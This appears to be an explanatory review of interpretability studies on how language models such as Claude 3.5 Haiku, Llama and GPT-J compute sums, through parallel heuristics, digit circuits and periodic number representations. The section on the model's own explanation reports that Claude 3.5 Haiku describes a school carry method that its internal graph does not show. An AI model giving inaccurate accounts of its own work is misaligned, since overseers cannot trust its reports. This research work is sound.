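Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36 + 59 as they had tested the acronym graph, by inhibiting one group of features at a time. If the paths are separate, inhibiting the features for the last digit of either number should disrupt the ones-digit path without changing the estimate of the sum's size.

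This is largely what happened. Inhibiting the last-digit feature for either number suppressed "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", while the size path, including "sum ~92", stayed mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for either number's approximate size suppressed the low-precision lookup features, the estimate of the sum and the more precise sum features that depend on that estimate, but not the ones-digit path. The "sum = _95" features therefore depend on both paths.

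The changes in the answer are harder to interpret, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into patterns in them. When the researchers inhibited "_6", the model confidently answered 98, which would fit the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they inhibited "_9", the model answered 91, whereas adding the remaining 6 to itself should have produced 92.

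Both wrong answers are still in the nineties, which is consistent with an intact size path. Few numbers are close to the estimate, so one of the two wrong answers could easily fit a tidy explanation by chance. The digits 8 and 1 may also be side effects of pushing the features below zero rather than results of a calculation the model would normally make.

Inhibiting the lookup feature "_6 + _9" spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5 numbers, as expected if the model still has an estimate of the sum's size but has lost the last digit. A range this narrow contains at most one number with any given last digit, so the size path is precise enough to identify the sum once the last digit is known.

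Inhibiting "sum = _95" spread the predictions over a wider range, perhaps because "sum ~92" was still active. This experiment can't show whether the inhibited features help determine the answer or only repeat what earlier features had determined. If they only repeated it, the answer might be expected to stay at 95, but inhibiting them also works against 95.

### Direct votes and later features

One way the ones-digit and size paths affect the answer is by directly raising the logits of certain numbers. The lookup feature "_6 + _9" raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, and the low-precision features raise those of numbers in the right range. These contributions add up most strongly on 95, which is a simple case of constructive interference.

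Second, both paths activate "sum = _95", which raises the logit of "95". Here the model combines the sum's last digit with its size before the output, much as the "say DAG" features combine letters in the acronym graph.

Almost no features represent the complete answer until the very last layers. Before that, the model has several partial answers, which Ameisen and colleagues compare to the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues had found in individual neurons. They describe their own picture as a "graph of heuristics" because simple rules about the inputs feed more complex rules about the output. Some contributions are cruder, such as a feature that promotes "simple" numbers (small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others like 360).

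Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in another way in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They propose that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix and combine them with a method called the Clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, and acknowledge that the features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

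### The same lookup feature in other texts

The lookup feature "_6 + _9" is also active in text without an explicit addition problem. In one example, a table of astronomical measurements lists the start and end of each observation. One observation starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. In another example, the costs in a table rise by about $9,000 per row, and the feature is active where the model has to predict $35,820 after $26,880.

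The companion paper examines a third case in detail. A list of academic references ends with an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to complete the year after "1". The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. Volume 36 is therefore from 1995, and the correct completion is "995".

The attribution graph for this prompt contains five kinds of feature that also appear in the ordinary addition problems: "add ~36", "add _6", "_6 + _9", "~36 + ~60" and "sum = _95". The other number comes from two groups of features unrelated to written sums, one responding to journals founded around 1960 and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0.

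The researchers then tested whether the lookup feature matters here. Normally, the model gives "995" a probability of 98.6%. They made two changes:

| Change to the lookup features | Most likely completions |
|---|---|
| None | 995 (98.6%) |
| "_6 + _9" set to −2 times its original value | 997 (54.8%), 993 (22.2%), 998 (8.5%) |
| "_6 + _9" set to −1 times its original value, and "_9 + _9" activated | 998 (66.6%), 995 (18.2%), 997 (7.2%) |

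Suppressing the feature left the model with a year in the 1990s but no clear last digit, much as in the calculation of 36 + 59. Replacing it with "_9 + _9" changed the model's most likely answer from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the answers 98 and 91, because the new last digit can be predicted from the substituted feature's label, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The replacement was incomplete, as 1995 still had a probability of 18.2%.

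The same experiment suggests that, at least in this case, the lookup feature's direct effect on the output mattered less than its effect on later features. Suppressing "_6 + _9" had only a weak direct effect, and most of the change came through the sum features and the features for particular completions. The researchers did not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it chooses the numbers to add.

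### When 9 is only an intermediate result

Sometimes a sum is only an intermediate step toward the number the model should write. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The graph contains a lookup feature for 4 + 5 and another for 3 × 9, along with features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9.

The 4 + 5 feature directly raises the logit of "9", as it does in an ordinary addition problem, although "9" is now the wrong answer. It also activates features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication, and these support the correct answer, "27".

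Another group of features responds to expressions in which a sum will be multiplied. These features help activate both lookup features. They also activate a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result and that lowers the output "9" more than any other.

This looks like an opposing pathway that keeps the model from answering too early, but the evidence for it is weak. The marking feature has little influence on "9" in the graph. The strongest inputs that lower "9" are error terms, which represent what the transcoder missed. The companion paper leaves open whether the suppression matters in the original model. It supports its account of this prompt with a graph rather than an intervention like the one on the journal citation.

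The example shows why a feature's contribution to the output does not fully describe what the feature does. Judged only by its direct effect on the output for this prompt, the 4 + 5 feature would count as a source of error, but it is mainly useful in the steps that follow.

### The model's own explanation

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in a conversation and then asked how it had found the answer. The model replied with the standard school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

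The researchers built a graph for the answer "95" in that longer prompt to check whether the conversation had changed how the model calculated. They found the same input, add, lookup and sum features as before. The model's explanation is correct about arithmetic, and its first step resembles the "_6 + _9" lookup. But it leaves out the size estimate and describes a carry that does not appear in the graph.

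The companion paper suggests that the mismatch may exist because the model learned the two skills differently. Its training data contained many explanations of addition written by people, and training rewarded the model for producing similar text. Nobody wrote down how a transformer should add within a single pass through its layers, so training shaped that process separately. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

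Caution is also warranted because this is one exchange about one sum, and "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that justifies the answer. On a normalised scale, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, almost twice the 11.5% for the 18-layer model, so the graph is incomplete and could omit some form of carrying. Even so, the interventions show that the model relies on a rough estimate of the sum, which it never mentions in its explanation.

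### Evidence from another model

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it. The 18-layer model has a similar graph, which suggests that the mechanism is not unique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Anthropic developed both models and the researchers studied them with the same method.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that models reuse their addition machinery. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a cycle of twelve.

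Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about days and months. Separate groups of these neurons each compute a different property of the sum, such as its last digit or whether it is even. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, several partial calculations run in parallel, though the two models split the work into different calculations.

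The researchers confirmed that these neurons affect the answer by changing the sum the neurons produce, which changed the predicted month. Goodfire, an interpretability company, notes in its post about the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that the researchers had to amplify the representation of the sum to many times its natural strength, so it calls the account compelling but incomplete.

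Llama-3.1-8B is also from 2024, so the study adds a second model family but not a newer generation. Neither model's results establish how current models add, especially those that write out intermediate steps before answering. A model that writes down a carried 1 can read it back from its own text, which Claude 3.5 Haiku could not do when it had to produce "95" immediately after the equals sign.

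## Heuristic neurons and digit circuits in open models

The idea that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules predates the graph for 36 + 59. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues proposed it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), where they studied whether models learn a general procedure, such as column addition, or memorise answers from their training data. They concluded that models do something in between, which they called a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the logits of numbers that fit it, and together these increases give the correct answer the highest logit.

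### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues mainly study Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and report similar results for Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts are short, such as "226 − 68 =", cover all four basic operations, and have single-token answers. To find the important components, they used only problems that the model got right.

They used activation patching, as in the acronym study, swapping in outputs from another, randomly chosen problem and measuring how far the probability moved from the right answer toward the other problem's answer. Only a few attention heads mattered. These copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. It predicted the answer reliably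 only at the "=" token, from layer 16 on.

They then patched the neurons in those layers one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly when all the other neurons in those layers were held at their average activity.

### What the neurons respond to

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activity over a grid of number pairs, much like the operand plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They recognised five kinds of rule:

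| Rule | The neuron is active when |
|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval such as 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder, as when the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the result, has certain digits in certain places, such as 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal |
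| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) |

An automated procedure then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that fit k problems, it took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and counted a match if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

Some of these neurons affect the answer directly. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information to later layers instead, much as the "add" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku feed its lookup features.

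### How weak rules single out one number

The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. Suppose four rules each add the same amount to the logits of the numbers that fit them: those from 150 to 180, those from 140 to 159, those that end in 8, and those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule fits at least 20 numbers between 0 and 999, but only 158 fits all four. This selection of rules is made up, and a real prompt involves many more neurons of unequal strength.

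| Rule removed | Numbers with the highest logit |
|---|---|
| None | 158 |
| 150 to 180 | 158 |
| 140 to 159 | 158 |
| Remainder of 2 | 158 |
| Ends in 8 | 152, 155, 158 |
| Both ranges | 34 numbers, from 8 to 998 |

The rules are partly complementary and partly redundant. If the model loses one range or the remainder rule, it still ranks 158 first by the same margin, but more numbers tie for second place. If it loses both ranges, it has no information about the answer's size.

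### Removing rules from the model

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar mixture when they set all the neurons for one rule to zero. For each rule, they compared 100 problems that fit it with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and for most rules it fell less on the other problems. They say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule, and because each problem draws on several rules.

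In a second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that should apply to each problem and removed neurons belonging to any of them. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The experiment is better evidence for the theory because the researchers chose the neurons using only the problem and its correct answer, without checking what each neuron did on that problem.

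The theory is less successful at explaining mistakes. The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected the wrong ones to have fewer matching neurons, but found that they had more. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on average for the problems the model got wrong, but this small difference doesn't help much in predicting which problems it will get wrong.

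### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that arithmetic in language models is more orderly than a bag of heuristics. They report that separate groups of MLP neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. This is surprising for a model like Llama-3-8B, which reads and writes "347" as one token and so doesn't need to split it into digits.

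To find the groups, they sorted 1,000 additions by the digits in each column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 belong to the same set for the units column because each requires 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which is high when the neuron's activity differs a lot between these sets but little within them. Neurons that scored above a threshold for a column made up that column's circuit. They did the same for subtraction.

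The causal test swaps one circuit's activity between two problems. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. If the units circuit controls only the last digit, replacing its activity on the first problem with its activity on the second should change 578 to 573. The table shows how often such a swap produced exactly the expected number on addition problems.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
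|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are much higher than chance, since the model can choose from hundreds of numbers. But the digit circuits are far from fully separate. When the researchers swapped the units circuit in Llama-3-8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the expected answer gained 31. Another 11 points went to the number that also took its tens digit from the other problem, and about 30 went to numbers that can't be made by combining the two answers' digits. The researchers also reported each circuit at the threshold that worked best, which favours their hypothesis.

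The circuits are also large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama-3-8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The circuits probably include many neurons whose activations vary with a digit but which do little to compute it.

None of these problems involves a carry, so each digit of the answer depends on only one column. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit's activity from a problem with a carry, 347 + 415 = 762, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the circuit also passed on the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units circuit seems to supply the digit while other components handle the carry. The study did not identify those components.

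### Errors in single digits

If a model computes digits separately, it should sometimes get one digit wrong and the rest right. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found this pattern when Llama-3-8B added enough numbers to make frequent mistakes. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often one other than the units digit. In their example, a model that should answer 833 is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums.

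If a model added values with a little random noise, its wrong answers would mostly be off by small amounts. Models' errors don't follow this pattern, so Levy and Geva suspected that models store numbers digit by digit. Their probes for individual digits reconstructed the whole number about 91% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B, while a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

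A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also altered the digits stored in Llama-3-8B. Given "375 + 0 =", they shifted the stored tens digit by 5, from 7 to 2, and checked whether the model answered 325. Such changes produced the exact number intended only 10% to 15% of the time, although about half of the answers were close to it. Altering the stored value of the whole number instead succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model therefore seems to use the digits, probably alongside other information about the number.

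### Looking one digit ahead

Carries are hard for models that write one digit per token, because they write the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that models handle carries by looking only one column ahead.

The carry into a column is

carry = ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋

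where t is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, c is the carry into that next column, and the brackets mean rounding down. A model that looks one column ahead has t but not c. When it adds two numbers, c is either 0 or 1, so the carry is uncertain only if t is 9. For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, which gives a carry of 1 whatever c is. For 147 + 255 they add up to 9, so the model has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

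With four numbers, c can be as high as 3, and the carry is uncertain whenever t ends in 7, 8 or 9. The model then has to guess the carry in more sums, which could explain why accuracy falls when there are more numbers to add.

They calculate that a model that guesses at random in the uncertain cases should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. In their tests with two numbers, Gemma-7B scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral-7B scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation treats every possible value of t as equally likely, whereas 9 is the most common sum of two digits (10 of the 100 possible pairs). If all digits are equally common, the rule predicts 95% for two numbers and 85% for four. Gemma's 98.0% would then mean that it got at least 80% of the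 uncertain cases right, which is better than guessing.

A more direct test, using five sets of 100 problems with different carries, supports the rule. Gemma and Mistral predicted the first digit poorly in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, whether or not a carry occurred, and well in the other three.

Llama-3-8B can write three digits in one token, so it has the same difficulty only between tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry into the thousands starts two columns to the right, in the tens. Its accuracy did not fall this way on 111,721 + 111,435, where the carry starts in the hundreds. The later study of digit circuits is also consistent with this. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit per token, and just before it wrote the hundreds digit, it had a large hundreds circuit, a tens circuit that mostly disappeared after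 a few layers, and no units circuit.

Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models in their lookahead study. The limit applies to answers a model gives without writing out intermediate steps.

### Stages from layer to layer

Parallel rules can still operate in a fixed order. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes could detect the form of the problem, such as whether the two numbers are equal, by about layer 14, and carries and sums by layer 19. They reached stable, high accuracy on the individual digits of the result only after layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31.

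It seems odd that the sum can be read before its digits. The experiments may partly explain this, because the sum probes had to distinguish between values such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, and had more training examples than the digit probes. The order of the last two stages is therefore doubtful. Yan also acknowledges that the study tests only when information can be read, not whether the model uses it.

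The earlier part of the sequence agrees better with the other studies of Llama-3-8B. In the digit-circuit experiments, the two numbers reached the final position at layers 15 and 16, and the researchers swapped circuits that ended at layer 24. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from layer 16 on. Several rules or circuits could therefore operate in parallel in the middle layers, after a stage that collects the numbers and before one that selects an output.

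### Symbols, words and code

These studies all relied mainly on bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models use the same neurons for word problems and Python code. The format affects performance. On one set of multiplications, Llama-3-8B answered 75% correctly when they were written in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

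The researchers ranked neurons by importance separately for each of the three formats. The rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreed less on larger sets. The model's support for the correct answer fell quickly when the researchers removed the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed the same number of random neurons.

Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures occur because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because the model uses a different circuit.

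This shows that the shared neurons can produce the answer in any of the three formats. It does not explain the failures, because the copied activity comes from a run that had already solved the same problem. The error could have arisen earlier, for example when the model selected which numbers in a word problem to combine.

The neurons' roles varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. Averaged over the four operations, only 31% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, though the figure for addition was 54%. Most neurons kept some labels and changed others, which could mean that they do slightly different jobs in each format or that the labels are imprecise.

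### One process at different scales

Digit circuits may contain many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. When Baeumel and colleagues examined the highest-scoring neurons in each circuit, they found one in the units circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999. Each rule depends only on the digit that its circuit produces. The check was small and done by eye, but it suggests that the two accounts describe the same neurons, individually in Nikankin and colleagues' work and in groups in Baeumel and colleagues'.

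Some rules, however, depend on more than one digit. Whether a number is divisible by 3 depends on all its digits, and whether it falls between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens. Both studies also found roughly the categories they looked for. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to their own list of rules, and the Fisher scores sorted neurons by digit column from the start. Neither method could have shown that the other's categories were wrong.

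Errors could help to separate the accounts, because each predicts different mistakes:

| Account | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Numbers that fit many of the same rules as the right answer |
| Digit circuits | One wrong digit, with the others correct |
| Size estimate and last digit, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A nearby number with the wrong last digit, or an answer off by exactly 10 |
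| One-digit lookahead, with two numbers | A digit off by one when the next column adds up to 9 |

The data don't settle the matter, since several accounts predict errors that are multiples of 10. A missed carry changes one digit, and so does a size estimate that is too far off. The evidence also comes from different tasks. Llama-3-8B made no mistakes on the additions used to find its digit circuits, while Levy and Geva counted errors on much longer sums.

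A sharper test would use sums where the accounts disagree. In 149 + 249, the middle digits add up to 8, so a model that looks one digit ahead can rule out a carry into the hundreds. The sum should be hard for a model that relies on a rough size estimate, because 49 + 49 is 98, just below 100. For 140 + 250, the predictions are reversed. The middle digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the ones digits, but 40 + 50 is only 90, which a reasonably good estimate would place below 100.

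## Addition with periodic number representations

Many patterns in arithmetic neurons repeat at regular intervals. A neuron for even results responds to every second number, and one for a particular last digit responds to every tenth. Several studies describe these patterns as waves. In this account, a model stores a number as positions on several circles and adds two numbers by adding angles. Each circle contributes a wave to the scores of the candidate answers, and the waves all peak at the right answer, in an almost literal case of constructive interference.

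### Numbers as angles

On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. With a period of 10, the number 36 is at 216° (after three full turns), the same position as 6, 16 and 26, because a number's position on this circle depends only on its last digit. With a period of 100, 36 is at 129.6° and shares its position only with 136, 236 and so on.

Adding two numbers adds their angles. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Their sum is 342°, which is the position of 95.

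A model can store an angle as two values, its cosine and its sine. With w = 2π/T, the values for the sum are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both formulas multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. The residual stream only adds, so attention heads or MLPs have to do the multiplying.

Scoring a candidate answer c is easier:

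cos(w(c − a − b)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For any given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can be part of the fixed direction that the model compares with its final vector. Each circle's contribution to the logit is then an ordinary dot product. If all the circles have equal weight, the total is

score(c) = sum of cos(2π(c − a − b)/T) over all periods T

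### Four waves that pick out 95

Suppose the sum is 95 and the model uses periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
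| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The short waves separate 95 from its neighbours but not from 85, because 95 and 85 differ by 10, which is a multiple of all three short periods (2, 5 and 10). Only the long wave separates 95 from 85, and the effect is weak. If these totals were logits, 95 would be about 18 times as probable as 94 but only 1.2 times as probable as 85. A model could widen the gap between 95 and 85 by giving the long wave more weight or by scaling up all four waves.

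Without noise, the long wave alone could identify any number from 0 to 99. But its values for 94 and 95 differ by only 0.002, so a little noise would reverse their order.

The long wave and the short waves are complementary. Without the long wave, 95 ties with the nine other numbers below 100 that end in 5. The short waves are partly redundant with one another. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit, so 95 still ranks first without period 10. Removing period 2 also leaves 95 first, but reduces its lead over 94 from 2.88 to 0.88.

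None of these waves can separate 95 from 195, since all four periods divide 100. Something else in the model has to determine the hundreds.

### Modular addition in a small transformer

Researchers first worked out this method in detail for modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to answer the others correctly, a delay known as grokking.

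The trained network relied on five waves, with periods from about 2.2 to 8.1. Because 113 is prime, each wave reaches its full height at only one of the 113 candidates, though it comes close at several others. Adding the five waves widens the gap between that candidate and the others. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits.

Removing any one of these waves from the logits made the network's predictions considerably worse, while removing everything except the five waves made them better. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a single wave, and the neurons following each wave affected the output almost entirely through that wave. This is some of the clearest evidence of parallel pathways in any transformer, though the network only did addition.

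*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits, even for modular addition.

### Ordinary addition in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found circles in a model that does ordinary addition, though there is less reason to expect them there because ordinary sums don't wrap around. They started with GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model already trained on general text, and trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of new problems correctly.

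The researchers broke each layer's contribution to the logits down into waves. On 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers. The sum of just the five largest waves in the final logits ranked the correct answer, 108, first.

They then removed either the long waves or the short ones from the model's components, separating the two at a period of about 10.4. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

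| Components changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. These are the errors to expect if the model lost its estimate of the sum's size in the first case and the last digit in the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku also computes these two parts separately.

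The table also shows that removing the short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when attention keeps its short waves, but by about 51 points when they are removed from attention too. The MLPs therefore partly make up for the loss in attention.

The waves seem to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, it developed no such short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from the pretrained model and held fixed. Those embeddings already contained waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

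### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models that had no extra training on addition. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.0%.

The researchers described each number with nine values: its position along a straight line, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line is a helix.

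To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran it on one sum and replaced its internal vector for the first number with the helix's version of a different number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, at the most effective layer for each method, the results were:

| Replacement vector | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the new number | 8.34 |
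| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The circles provide most of the effect, and the line adds little. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

In GPT-J's version of the Clock algorithm, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into logits.

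A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors very closely. But when the researchers added numbers by their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80% right. As with the long wave in the example, neighbouring numbers are too close together on the line.

GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with a sum of waves. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Numbers that are off by 10 have cosine scores closest to that of the right answer. Missed carries are a less likely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. But a model that computes each digit separately could also make errors like these.

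### What the helix leaves unexplained

The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weakest at its middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers and for their sum, but could not isolate the multiplication that should produce the sum's helix from the other two. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for how the models represent numbers than for how they add them.

The helix for the sum also explained less of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. The researchers suspect that Llama's MLP, which unlike the others multiplies two signals inside each neuron, lets it use other methods too.

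Other tasks seem to need information that the helix lacks. In GPT-J, the nine directions of greatest variation worked better than the helix for dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100, so the fit for two-digit numbers may not extend to larger ones. The neurons that write the answer raise and lower logits at regular intervals, but simple waves don't describe their effects well.

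### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama-3.1-8B arranges the twelve months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. For example, it computes 8 + 6 to find the month six months after August.

The model's mistakes are further evidence for this. For offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when the answer wrapped into another year. Wrapping should make no difference to addition on a circle of twelve months.

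For more direct evidence, the researchers took the part of layer 18's output that carries the answer to a question about months and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model answered with the sum, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Even when the model had originally given the wrong month, the sum was correct in 63% of cases, so many of its errors probably arise when it converts the sum back to a month.

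The answers that are 100 too high make sense if the model represents numbers as positions on circles. The researchers found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. They suggest the model leaves out the hundreds because sums about months are always small.

### Changing the sum inside the model

To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find them in ordinary addition problems. They then used the probes on questions about months, weekdays and hours, moving the model's position on several circles to the angles for a different sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the positions to the angles for 6 should change the answer to June.

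The method worked on all three tasks when results were averaged over many prompts, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. It worked for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Because the method moved several circles at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

Removing neurons gives evidence of their effect at normal strength. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without the 28 addition neurons in layer 18. The three calendar and clock tasks use offsets of up to one full cycle.

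| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only these 28 in the layer's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Each group of these neurons matches one of the periods, and the period-2 group has two neurons, for odd and even sums. When the researchers removed only these two on the months task, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring months with the wrong parity. The cosine score predicts this shift when a model loses its period-2 wave.

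Some of the other evidence is only correlational. Plots of layer 18 show the sums arranged in circles of 2, 5 and 10 on every task, and individual neurons respond in similar patterns across tasks. Goodfire acknowledges that finding these patterns does not by itself show that the model uses them. Probes found no circle of the possible answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This suggests that the model doesn't add on that circle, but a probe can miss information that is there.

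The experiments gave conflicting evidence about how the model numbers the weekdays. The swapping results made most sense if Monday counted as 5, but moving the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers do not claim to understand this numbering, and they did not study how the model converts a sum back into a day, month or hour.

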